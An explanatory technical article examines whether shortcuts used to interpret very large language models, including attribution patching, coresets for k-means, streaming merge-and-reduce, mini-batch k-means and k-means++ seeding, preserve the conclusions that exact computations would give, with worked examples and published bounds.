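# Do scalable approximations preserve interpretability conclusions on frontier-sized models?

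## What shortcuts does interpretability take on large models, and what does it mean for a conclusion to survive them?

Interpretability research studies which parts of a trained model produce a given behaviour and what information those parts carry. Researchers can often compute the quantity they want exactly on a small model, but on a very large one they usually approximate it by sampling the data, processing it in small portions, shortening the vectors, or estimating the outcome of an experiment without running it. These methods scale, meaning that the computation they need stays feasible as models grow. Whether the findings stay the same depends on the kind of finding.

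### Inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and its length is the model's width. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Neurons, units that each output a single number, then transform each token's vector separately. Heads and neurons are both components, parts that a researcher can study or alter individually. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed.

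A gradient gives, for each number inside the network, the rate at which some output would change if that number changed slightly. Software computes all these rates in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the model. Much of the appeal of gradients in interpretability comes from this efficiency.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Each layer has 128 attention heads and 53,248 neurons, for a total of 16,128 heads and about 6.7 million neurons.

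Researchers draw several kinds of conclusions about a large model, and each has an exact reference, the full computation that a shortcut approximates. To show that a component matters, the reference is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with one from another input and measures the change in output. To show that the model represents a concept, researchers look for a direction among the activations that responds to it, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. The reference is the dictionary it would learn from all the activations. For a claim that certain inputs group together, the reference is a clustering of every activation. For a claim that a training text caused an output, it is retraining the model without that text. For a claim that two models are alike, it is a comparison of their activations over the whole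 set of inputs.

### Why exact work is out of reach

Storage is the simplest obstacle. One activation of Llama 3 405B holds 16,384 numbers, or 32,768 bytes at two bytes each. A billion tokens produce about 33 terabytes of activations at a single layer, which is about 40 times the size of the model's weights, and about 4.1 petabytes across all 126 layers.

A researcher can avoid storing activations by recomputing them whenever an algorithm needs them, but then every pass over the data requires running the model again. Running the model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. On a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one pass over a billion tokens takes about 23 days, and an exact clustering algorithm may need dozens of passes.

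Activation patching requires at least one run per component per prompt. With a 20-token prompt and the same idealised processor, testing every head in Llama 3 405B takes about 11 minutes. A hundred prompts take 18 hours, which is feasible for a well-funded group. Testing every neuron takes three days for one prompt and more than ten months for a hundred. Testing heads two at a time, to find those that back each other up, involves 130 million pairs and takes about two months per prompt. Actual experiments run far slower than this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the compute for one refined gradient method, applied head by head to models of only 8 billion parameters and up, at about 25 GPU-days per task.

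Retraining is the hardest reference to obtain. Training Meta's 405B model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 3,000 years on that same single processor. Measuring the exact effect of deleting one document would require nearly as much computation again, and each further document would require another retraining run.

### Four kinds of shortcut

The most common shortcut is to use only part of the data. Researchers estimate a component's importance from a few dozen prompts, describe a neuron from the few texts that activate it most, or cluster a small weighted subset of activations. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds a dictionary of directions by selecting individual activations. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder, which made it feasible to build a dictionary for Llama 3.1 405B. However, small samples can miss rare concepts. If a concept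 appears once in a million tokens on average, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Processing data in small batches, or in a single pass, lets an algorithm discard each activation after use. Researchers train sparse autoencoders this way and often run large clustering jobs the same way. The result can depend on the order of the data and on the random starting point, so two runs over the same data may give different results.

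Researchers usually compress vectors by multiplying them by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the vectors have entries. They do this most when tracing outputs back to training texts, because the gradient for a single training example has one entry per parameter, which comes to 810 gigabytes for Llama 3 405B. Compression can roughly preserve the distances and angles between vectors, but individual coordinates lose their meaning.

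Some shortcuts use a gradient to estimate an intervention's effect by linear extrapolation from the model's current state, instead of making the change and observing the result. Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching this way, for all components at once. Influence functions use the same approach to estimate the effects of retraining.

Errors in gradient estimates are harder to notice than errors from sampling, batching or random compression. Those three methods involve chance, so repeating the analysis with a new random seed reveals at least part of the error as disagreement between runs. A gradient estimate on a fixed prompt gives the same number every time, however wrong it is, so a researcher has to run some exact interventions, or calculate how sharply the output curves, to find the error. Errors also accumulate when a study combines shortcuts. For example,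 a study of training data may sample the documents, replace retraining with gradients and then compress the gradients, so its final ranking contains errors from all three steps.

### Value, selection and claim

An approximation can agree with the exact computation at three levels. It preserves the value if its numbers are close to the exact ones. It preserves the selection if it picks out the same items, such as the ten most important attention heads. It preserves the claim if the researcher's conclusion stays true.

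Suppose that a researcher measures the effect of four attention heads on a task, once exactly and once with a shortcut.

| Head | Exact effect | Approximate effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.96 | −4.0% |
| B | 0.97 | 1.00 | +3.1% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.61 | +1.7% |
| D | 0.30 | 0.29 | −3.3% |

Every score moves by less than 5%, but the top-ranked head changes from A to B. A paper that reports "head A matters most" would now name the wrong head, while the claim "A and B matter far more than D" would be right with either ranking.

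The exact scores show which orderings an approximation could change. If every positive score can move by up to a fraction ε in either direction, A is certain to stay ahead of B only when the exact ratio A/B exceeds (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). That threshold is about 1.11 for ε = 5%, already above the table's ratio of 1.03, and it rises to 1.5 for ε = 20%. A head that scores far above the others keeps its rank even under a crude method, but heads with scores close to a cutoff can change order even under a good one. A researcher who uses a shortcut has to judge these gaps from the approximate scores, because the exact ones aren't available.

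A shortcut can fail at one of the three levels and still pass at another. If it halves every score, all the values are badly wrong but the ranking is unchanged. The same halving would overturn a claim about size, such as that the model loses most of its accuracy when head A is removed, even though the shortcut selects exactly the right heads. A claim can also survive a changed selection, as when two heads do the same job and the shortcut picks one instead of the other.

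In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The accepted circuit for the task they studied, meaning the small set of components that carries it out, has about 20 heads, so a cutoff at 20 in the attribution ranking would leave this head out. But attribution patching recovered 95% of the heads that activation patching placed in the top 20, so a claim about the circuit's general make-up is much safer than a claim about that head.

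### Measures of agreement

Relative error measures how well a shortcut preserves values. It is the absolute difference between the approximate and exact values, divided by the exact value. It becomes useless when the exact value is close to zero, as it is for most components in most tasks. Zhang and Wang avoid this problem by averaging the absolute errors of the five components with the largest exact effects, then dividing by the range of the exact scores.

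Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. In the table above, five pairs agree and one does not, so the value is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of rank positions, and gives 0.8 for the same data. Zhang and Wang found Kendall values from 0.35 to 0.72 between attribution patching and activation patching, depending on the model and task. If there are no ties, the two methods order between 68% and 86% of pairs alike, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Rank correlation counts a swap between two negligible heads as heavily as a swap at the top, so it can be low when the important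 heads are all at the top of both rankings, or high when one of them is missing from the top of one.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of 20 heads that share 19 have a Jaccard index of 19/21, or 0.90, while two that share half their heads score only 0.33. In the four-head example, the index is 0 for the single top head and 1 for the top two, so a Jaccard figure means little without the selection size.

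The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same items. It looks at every pair of items and counts how often the two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. It then corrects for luck:

adjusted Rand index = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If an exact method splits six activations into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and an approximate method splits them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the two agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%. Groups of these sizes would agree on 51% of pairs by chance, so the adjusted index is only 0.32, even though just one activation has moved. One misplaced activation lowers the index sharply in an example this small but barely changes it when there are thousands.

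### What "frontier-sized" means in late 2026

Frontier-sized now means roughly one trillion parameters or more, so Llama 3 405B is no longer near the top of the range. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI reported in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model still trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of the same network. Moonshot AI released the successor's weights in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), a week after the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

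Most models of this size are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of neurons and a given token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion per token, spread over 93 layers. With this design, a model's size no longer predicts how much work it takes to interpret. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 379 billion parameters, close to Llama's total, but with 61 layers and a width of only 6,144. A billion tokens of its activations fill about 0.75 petabytes, less than a fifth of Llama's figure. However, its experts contain some 20 million neurons, three times as many as Llama has, so testing them one by one takes more work. Even when a model's weights are open, researchers may lack the hardware to run it. At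 two bytes a parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes, far more than the processors in a single ordinary server can hold in memory.

Outsiders do not know the size of the leading closed models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer it from how many obscure facts a model can recall, after calibrating the method on 93 open models. The estimates are uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of 3 trillion parameters is compatible with roughly 1 to 9 trillion. An early version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, questioned whether the paper had conclusively shown that figure. Li now gives a range for each closed model instead of a single figure.

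Disclosure has been getting worse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the average fell from 58 points out of 100 to 40 in a year, though they also changed the indicators between editions. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which publish the weights of their flagship models, averaged 30 points. An outside researcher can patch components and collect activations in a model with open weights, but can't establish which text caused an output without the training data. Only the developer can do any of this with a closed model.

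## What does a coreset guarantee, and how large must it be?

For clustering, there is a precise theory of how much a sample can miss. A researcher who wants to show that certain activations group together usually runs k-means. The method looks for k points, called centres, that lie close to the data, and assigns each activation to the cluster of its nearest centre. The k-means cost of a set of centres S on a data set P is a single sum:

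cost(P, S) = sum over every point p in P of (distance from p to its nearest centre in S)²

A lower cost means tighter clusters, and k-means tries to find the k centres with the lowest cost.

### Every set of centres

A coreset is a small weighted set of points that replaces the full data. A point with weight 500 counts as 500 points at the same location. The weighted set Ω is an ε-coreset of P if, for every possible set S of k centres,

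(1 − ε) · cost(P, S) ≤ cost(Ω, S) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(P, S)

This guarantee is much stronger than ordinary sampling accuracy because it holds for every possible set of centres. A random sample can estimate the cost of one set of centres fixed in advance quite well. But a clustering algorithm chooses its centres after seeing the sample, and it favours centres that happen to have a low cost on that sample. A coreset limits how far this cost can be from the cost on the full data, because the error bound also holds for whichever centres the algorithm chooses.

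A researcher can therefore solve the problem on the coreset and use the answer on the whole data set. Let S_Ω be the best centres for the coreset and S* the best centres for the full data. Then

cost(P, S_Ω) ≤ cost(Ω, S_Ω) / (1 − ε) ≤ cost(Ω, S*) / (1 − ε) ≤ cost(P, S*) · (1 + ε) / (1 − ε)

The first and last steps use the coreset guarantee, and the middle one holds because S_Ω is the best solution on the coreset. *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning* (2017) simplifies the final factor to 1 + 3ε for ε up to 1/3. With ε = 0.1, the unsimplified factor means that the centres found on the coreset give an objective value on the full data at most about 22% above the best possible. Practical algorithms rarely find the exact optimum, even on a small set, so their own approximation factor usually multiplies this one.

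A researcher can also reuse the same coreset to try different starting points, use fewer centres, or restrict the centres, without returning to the full data. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓ_p Subspace Approximation* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) calls a coreset with this property strong. A weak coreset only has to preserve the lowest achievable cost or a near-optimal solution.

A coreset preserves the total cost to within a permitted error, but not necessarily the clusters. A small cluster can disappear if losing it changes the total by less than that error.

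### Sampling by importance

Uniform sampling gives every point the same chance of selection, so it works badly when a few points account for much of the cost. Suppose 99 points on a line are at position 0 and one is at position 10. A single centre at 0 has a squared-distance cost of 100, all from the distant point. A uniform sample of ten points, each with weight 10, misses the distant point nine times out of ten, in which case the estimated cost is 0. If the sample includes it, the estimate is 1,000. The estimates average to the true cost, but no single estimate is close to it.

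With two centres, sampling can also make the solution worse. The best solution puts one centre at 0 and the other at 10, so every point lies on a centre. If the sample lacks the distant point, nothing in it leads an algorithm to put a centre at 10.

Sensitivity sampling fixes this by choosing points in proportion to their sensitivity. A point's sensitivity is the largest share of the total cost that it can make up under any set of centres. With one centre, the distant point has a sensitivity of 1, because it makes up the entire cost when the centre is at 0. Each of the other points has a sensitivity of 1/99, reached when the centre is at 10. Sensitivity sampling therefore selects the distant point in half of all draws.

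Exact sensitivities are usually infeasible to compute for k-means, so practical methods use a rough solution to estimate them. Bansal, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means*, analysed this procedure:

1. Find k centres, A, whose cost is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
2. For each point p, in a cluster C of that solution, compute the probability

   μ(p) = ¼ · [ 1/(k·|C|) + cost(p, A)/(k·cost(C, A)) + cost(p, A)/cost(P, A) + Δ/cost(P, A) ]

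   where |C| is the number of points in the cluster and Δ is their average cost.
3. Draw m points independently with these probabilities.
4. Give each drawn point the weight 1/(m·μ(p)).

The term 1/(k·|C|) divides a quarter of the draws equally among the clusters that the rough solution found, however small they are. The terms with cost(p, A) make points far from their centre more likely to be drawn, relative either to their own cluster or to the whole data set. The term with Δ does the same for points in spread-out clusters. The weights correct for the unequal probabilities, so the estimated cost of any fixed set of centres is right on average.

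In the example, a rough solution with its centre at 0 gives the distant point a probability of 0.505 and every other point 0.005, very close to the exact proportions. Fewer than one in a thousand samples of ten draws miss the distant point. A typical sample includes it five times, with a weight of 0.198 each time, and the other five draws each have a weight of 20. For a centre at 0, the estimated cost from this sample is 99, against a true cost of 100. For a centre at 10, it is 10,000, against 9,900. Estimates vary between samples. With ten draws, the standard error for the centre at 0 is about 31%, and reducing it to 10% takes about a hundred draws.

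In interpretability work, sensitivity sampling requires running the model on all the text before choosing what to keep, because the sampling probabilities depend on every point. Uniform sampling requires running it only on the sampled text. A coreset built by sensitivity sampling still saves storage and speeds up repeated clustering. Researchers can also spread the work over many machines, because the union of coresets for separate parts of the data is a coreset for the whole.

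### How many points a coreset needs

The required number of draws depends on how many sets of centres the sample has to get right at once. For one fixed set, about σ²/ε² draws are enough, where σ² is the variance of a single draw's estimate divided by the square of the true cost. Covering N sets takes about log N times as many draws. There are infinitely many sets of centres, so proofs replace them with a finite grid that comes close enough to all of them. In high dimensions, the logarithm of the grid's size is about k/ε². Since σ² can be as large as the smaller of k and 1/ε², this argument gives a coreset size of k²/ε⁴ or k/ε⁶, whichever is smaller. Huang and Vishnoi (2020) reached this size in *Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces*.

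Later proofs use a series of grids, from coarse to fine, a technique known as chaining. A fine grid has more members, but moving between neighbouring members changes the cost less, so the two effects partly cancel. With this technique, Cohen-Addad, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Coresets for Euclidean k-Means*, completed an upper bound of order

min( k^1.5/ε², k/ε⁴ )

ignoring constants and logarithms. They used a more elaborate sampling scheme, and Bansal and colleagues later showed that plain sensitivity sampling achieves the same size. Neither the number of data points nor the length of the vectors appears in the bound. A coreset for a trillion activations need not be any larger than one for a billion.

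Many researchers expected the required size to be smaller still. In *Towards Optimal Lower Bounds for k-median and k-means Coresets*, Cohen-Addad, Larsen and colleagues (2022) proved that some data sets require about k/ε² points, and conjectured that this was always enough. Their hard example has about k/ε² points, each one unit from the origin along its own axis. If a coreset keeps only a small fraction of them, we can split the kept points into k groups and place a centre in the average direction of each group. The kept points are then closer to their centres than the discarded points are, by a fraction of order ε, so the coreset underestimates the cost.

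The conjecture was wrong. Huang, Li and Wu (2022), in *On Optimal Coreset Construction for Euclidean (k, z)-Clustering*, built data in which a single centre affects points in many clusters at once. A coreset for this data needs about k/ε⁴ points whenever ε is above roughly k^(−1/4). For smaller errors, the upper and lower bounds did not match until October 2026, when Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Coreset Bounds for (k, z)-Clustering in Euclidean and Doubling Metrics*, proved that k^1.5/ε² points are necessary. The optimal worst-case size is now known for every k and ε, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

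The table gives the resulting sizes, along with the smaller size that is possible for well-separated data.

| Centres (k) | Worst case, ε = 0.2 | Worst case, ε = 0.1 | Worst case, ε = 0.05 | Well separated, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 million | 3.2 million | 13 million | 0.1 million |
| 10,000 | 6.3 million | 100 million | 400 million | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 63 million | 1 billion | 13 billion | 10 million |

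Separating fine-grained concepts could easily require 100,000 clusters. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case coreset then has about a billion points. One layer produces that many activations from a billion tokens of text. If those activations are the whole data set, the guarantee provides no compression.

Constants and logarithmic factors increase the bound further. The proof in *Improved Coresets for Euclidean k-Means* includes a factor of log¹⁰(k/ε), which exceeds 10¹¹ at this scale (using natural logarithms). This factor comes from the method of proof and doesn't appear in the k/ε⁴ lower bound, so the true requirement could be far smaller. But nobody can use the theorem as it stands to choose a sample size for 100,000 clusters.

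The finite width of a model's activations doesn't help either. The hard data that Huang, Li and Wu constructed needs only about kε² dimensions, which is about 1,000 in this example and far below the width of Llama 3 405B.

### When the data is easier

Worst-case data sets are elaborate constructions, and there is no reason to expect a language model's activations to look like them. One measure of how easy a data set is to cluster is how much the last centre reduces the error. A data set is β-stable if the best clustering with k − 1 centres has at least 1 + β times the error of the best clustering with k. Bansal and colleagues showed that when β is a constant, sensitivity sampling needs only about k/ε² points. The researcher doesn't have to know β or change the algorithm. For 100,000 clusters and ε = 0.1, the coreset shrinks from a billion points to 10 million, or about 330 gigabytes of Llama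 activations.

However, stability is a demanding condition when k is large. The error estimate behind the result implies a size of about k/(βε²), which improves on k/ε⁴ only if β is greater than ε². At ε = 0.1, going from 100,000 centres to 99,999 would have to raise the total cost by more than 1%. This is plausible for a handful of distinct groups, but much less so for 100,000 overlapping concepts. Another common definition of well-clustered data, perturbation resilience, requires the best clustering to stay the same when distances change by up to a fixed factor. Bansal and colleagues found that this condition doesn't reduce the worst-case coreset size.

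Low intrinsic dimension can also reduce the coreset size needed. Activations may have thousands of coordinates and still lie near a much simpler shape. The doubling dimension D measures this simplicity by how many smaller balls are needed to cover the data in any ball, with 2^D balls of half the radius always being enough. Sensitivity sampling needs about kD/ε² points. With D = 20, the example needs 200 million points, a fifth of the worst case. At ε = 0.1, the advantage disappears once D reaches about 100.

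A researcher who only wants to find good centres may also not need the full guarantee, which covers every set of centres, including ones that no algorithm would return. A weaker bound for this purpose applies even to uniform sampling. *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* (Huang, Li and Wu, 2026) cites and extends such a bound for data inside a ball of radius 1. The best k centres for n randomly sampled points have an average cost per point within about √(k/n) of the optimum, up to constants and logarithms. With 100,000 centres and 10 million sampled points, the excess is about 0.1 before those factors.

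That excess is an absolute amount, measured in units of the squared radius, not a percentage of the cost. An excess of up to 0.1 is tolerable when the average squared distance to the nearest centre is 0.5, but that bound guarantees almost nothing when the clusters are tight and the average is 0.01. The distant point in the earlier example shows the same weakness, because a uniform sample that misses one point in a million barely changes the average cost, even if that point is the only example of a rare concept.

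### Setting outliers aside

Because k-means squares distances, a few very distant points can dominate the objective and attract centres of their own. *Towards Tight Robust Coresets for k-Medians Clustering* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small number of planted outliers can hide the real clusters. Robust clustering ignores the m points farthest from the centres. A robust coreset has to preserve the objective on the remaining points for every set of centres and every number of outliers up to m. This is difficult because moving the centres slightly can change which points count as outliers.

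The 2026 paper on robust coresets settles the optimal size, again up to logarithms. For k-means it is about

m + min( k/ε⁴, k^1.5/ε² + k√m/ε )

The construction keeps the most distant points (at most 2m) and samples the rest. For 1,000 clusters, ε = 0.1 and a million outliers, it needs about 11 million points, compared with 3.2 million for ordinary k-means. The 2025 paper's bound for the same case was about 103 million. For 100,000 clusters, ordinary k-means already needs a billion points, so another million makes almost no difference.

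Whether to set outliers aside depends on what they are. Some distant activations may be artefacts of formatting or token position. Others may be rare concepts that the researcher hoped to find, and a robust method would exclude them.

### Subspaces and dictionaries

Much of interpretability looks for directions instead of cluster centres, and the usefulness of coresets for this task varies greatly. The simplest case is fitting a subspace, a flat surface of k dimensions through the origin that lies close to the data. Fitting it by minimising the sum of squared distances is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most. *Dimensionality Reduction of Massive Sparse Datasets Using Coresets* (2015) defines a coreset for this problem as a weighted subset of the data that approximately preserves that sum for every k-dimensional subspace.

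Lin and colleagues studied versions of the problem that raise distances to a power p other than 2. Powers below 2 give outliers less influence. For p from 1 up to but not including 2, they proved that about k/ε² points are enough for a k-dimensional subspace, which nearly matches the known lower bound. For a 1,000-dimensional subspace and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 activations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For p above 2, the size grows to k^(p/2)/ε².

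PCA itself hardly needs a coreset. One pass over the activations can sum the products of every pair of coordinates into a table, which is enough to compute PCA exactly. For Llama 3 405B, the table has 268 million entries and takes up about one gigabyte at four bytes per entry, regardless of the number of activations.

Sparse dictionary learning is closer to what a sparse autoencoder does. It looks for a dictionary of k directions that can approximate each activation well using a combination of at most r of them. k-means is the special case where every point uses exactly one dictionary entry, with a coefficient of 1. In *Sketching Algorithms for Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Dexter, Woodruff and colleagues (2023) observed that each choice of r directions spans a subspace, so the cost of a dictionary is the sum of squared distances from each activation to the nearest of these subspaces. A coreset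 that preserves the cost for every such collection of subspaces therefore works for dictionary learning too.

The difficulty is the number of subspaces. A dictionary of 16 directions used two at a time has 120 subspaces, while one of 100,000 directions used 50 at a time has about 10¹⁸⁵. Dexter and colleagues obtained an efficient algorithm only when k, r and 1/ε are fixed constants, and its running time grows extremely fast with k and r. An earlier coreset, from 2013, needs a nearly optimal dictionary to start from, so it can't help a researcher who is still looking for one.

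Sparse autoencoders are even further from what these theorems cover. They usually restrict coefficients to be positive and compute them with a single trained layer, which may not find the best combination, so they minimise a different objective. The coreset guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that a sparse autoencoder trained on a sample would score well on all the activations, let alone that it would contain the same features as one trained on all of them.

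## What do one-pass, mini-batch and random-projection methods guarantee?

Sensitivity sampling takes at least two passes over the activations, because it needs a rough clustering before it can sample points. Merge-and-reduce builds a coreset in a single pass. Mini-batch k-means updates its centres from small random samples, and random projection shortens each activation vector as the model produces it. Each method has theoretical guarantees, but they bound different quantities.

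### Merging summaries up a tree

Merge-and-reduce relies on the fact that coresets for separate parts of the data combine into a coreset for the whole. It also needs a second property, which *New Frameworks for Offline and Streaming Coreset Constructions* (2016) sets out: an ε-coreset of a δ-coreset is still a coreset of the original data, with an error of about ε + δ. The algorithm applies these properties over and over:

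1. Read a block of activations, build a coreset of it and discard the block.
2. Whenever two coresets cover the same number of blocks, merge them and build a coreset of the result.
3. At the end of the stream, take the union of the coresets that remain.

The algorithm merges coresets in a binary tree, and it holds one coreset in memory for each 1 in the binary form of the number of blocks read. After 1,000 blocks, it holds six coresets, which cover 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 blocks.

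A thousand blocks give a tree of about ten levels, and the error compounds at each level. With a 10% error per level, the final objective value could be too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. To keep the total error near 10%, each level can add only about 1%, since 1.01¹⁰ is about 1.10. In general, a point in a stream of length n goes through about log n merges, so *Turning Big data into tiny data* (2018) sets the error of each merge to about ε/log n.

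Cutting the error from 10% to 1% makes each coreset at least 100 times larger, because coreset sizes grow at least as fast as 1/ε². For 1,000 clusters, the worst-case size rises from 3.2 million points to 316 million. The method only saves anything if each block is larger than its coreset, so a ten-level tree needs a stream of more than 300 billion activations. A billion activations are enough for about four levels, with 16 blocks of 62.5 million activations, each reduced by less than a fifth to a coreset of about 51 million points.

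Newer streaming algorithms remove this overhead. *Space-Optimal Streaming Algorithms via Efficient Encodings* (Wang, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) gives the extra memory for merge-and-reduce with coresets of order k/ε⁴ as a factor of log⁴ n. Taken at face value, with natural logarithms, that is about 180,000 for a billion activations. The paper's own algorithm avoids this factor by first thinning the stream, keeping each activation with a probability based on how much of the cost so far that activation could account for. Few activations remain, so the merge-and-reduce tree built on them is short.

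The algorithm then compresses the points it stores. It keeps one rough set of centres for the whole stream at full precision and records each other stored point as an offset from the nearest centre. It rounds each coordinate of the offset to a power of a number slightly above 1 and stores only the exponent. For vectors of length d, this takes about dk/ε⁴ numbers up to logarithmic factors, the same as an ordinary coreset of order k/ε⁴ points.

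*Fast, Space-Optimal Streaming Algorithms for Clustering and Subspace Embeddings* (Cohen-Addad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reached the same memory bound, with a processing time per point that grows with log k instead of k. So in theory, reading the data once no longer takes much more memory than having all of it available. But streaming can't make the coreset smaller than the offline optimum, which is about a billion points in the worst case for 100,000 clusters and a 10% error.

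Cohen-Addad and colleagues point out that a one-pass clustering algorithm with much less memory than the dataset needs can output cluster centres but not a label for every point. So to find out which texts belong to a cluster, the researcher has to run the model again and assign each activation to its nearest centre.

### Updating centres from small batches

The standard k-means procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between two steps. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points. Every round needs a full pass over the data. In 2010, Sculley, in *Web-Scale K-Means Clustering*, proposed a cheaper version that uses a small random batch in each round:

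1. Draw b points uniformly at random.
2. Assign each of them to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre part of the way towards the mean of the batch points assigned to it:

   new centre = (1 − α) · old centre + α · batch mean

4. Repeat for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

The learning rate α controls how far a centre moves. In the standard version it shrinks over time, so the centres eventually settle whether or not they have reached a good position.

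Batch size matters a great deal when there are many clusters. scikit-learn's *MiniBatchKMeans*, a widely used implementation, has a default batch size of 1,024 points. With 100,000 centres, a batch of that size can move only about 1% of them. If the clusters are equally large, each centre receives one point on average after about 98 batches.

Later software, including scikit-learn, can also stop early when a measure of progress falls below a threshold. If the learning rate doesn't shrink, it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever reaches that threshold, but Schwartzman (2023) proved that it does in *Mini-batch k-means terminates within O(d/ε) iterations*. The theorem assumes that each of a point's d coordinates lies between 0 and 1, and it divides the k-means cost by the number of points, so the cost can't exceed d. The algorithm stops when an update improves the cost on the current batch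 by less than ε. With batches of order (d/ε)², up to logarithmic factors, it stops within order d/ε iterations with high probability.

The main difficulty in the proof is that each update fits the centres to the batch, so an improvement on the batch might not carry over to the full data. Schwartzman showed that if the batch is large enough and each cluster's learning rate is the square root of its share of the batch, an update that lowers the cost on the batch by ε lowers it on the full data by at least ε/5. Since the cost on the full data starts at d or less, it can fall by this much at most 5d/ε times.

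In this theorem, ε is an absolute change in the average squared distance between activations and their centres, not a percentage, so the bound is demanding here. Suppose a researcher rescales activations of width 16,384 to the required range, and a typical coordinate then differs from its centre by 0.05. The average squared distance is 16,384 × 0.05², or about 41. To stop when an update improves this by less than 1%, the researcher has to set ε to 0.41. The theorem then requires batches on the order of 1.6 billion activations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and allows about 40,000 iterations.

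Jourdan and Schwartzman (2024), in *Mini-Batch Kernel k-Means*, replaced the dimension with the length of the longest vector in a theorem that covers ordinary k-means as a special case. If the researcher scales every activation to length 1, the batch size is of order 1/ε² times a squared logarithm, whatever the model's width. For an average cost of 0.4 and the same 1% threshold, this gives about 40 million activations per batch, ignoring constants. They also tested both learning rates on four small datasets, the largest with 70,000 images, and found that Schwartzman's gave better clusterings than scikit-learn's.

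Schwartzman's theorem guarantees stopping, but not a good solution or even a local optimum, where another round of Lloyd's algorithm wouldn't help. An earlier analysis claimed convergence to a local optimum, with error proportional to 1/t after t iterations. Schwartzman pointed out that its notation hid a factor of at least n², which is 10¹⁸ for a billion points.

Chen, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Provably faster randomized and quantum algorithms for k-means clustering via uniform sampling*, bounded something closer to what an interpretability researcher cares about, the position of the centres. They compared one mini-batch step with one full step of Lloyd's algorithm from the same starting centres, in the simple version where each centre moves all the way to its batch mean. For clusters of equal size, every centre lands within a distance ε of its full-data position, with probability at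 least 90%, if the batch has at least

40 · k² · φ/ε²

points, where φ is the average squared distance from a point to the mean of its cluster. (A second condition matters only when ε is large.) With 100,000 clusters and an ε of 10% of the typical distance to the mean, that is 40 trillion activations. If the researcher only needs the centres to be accurate on average, k² becomes k and the requirement falls to 400 million.

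The guarantee is weaker when clusters differ in size, because the bound then replaces k with the total number of points divided by the size of the smallest cluster. If the smallest cluster holds one in a million activations, k is replaced by a million. The guarantee also covers only a single step, and small differences can build up over many steps.

### The quality of the starting centres

Schwartzman's theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the objective on the full data keeps falling until the algorithm stops. The final solution is therefore at least as good as the starting one, but any guarantee of its quality has to come from the starting centres.

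The usual way to choose the starting centres is k-means++. It picks the first centre uniformly at random from the data, then each further centre from the data points with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre so far. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved in 2007 that, with these centres, the expected sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the optimum. For 100,000 clusters, the factor is about 108. *Improved Guarantees for k-means++ and k-means++ Parallel* (2020) reduced the 8 to 5, which lowers the factor to about 68.

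In November 2026 Reddy, in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++*, settled the question with a proof that a computer has checked. For k of 19 or more, the exact worst-case factor is

2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) + 2

For 100,000 clusters this is 26.2, and since some data sets come arbitrarily close to it, no later analysis can improve on it.

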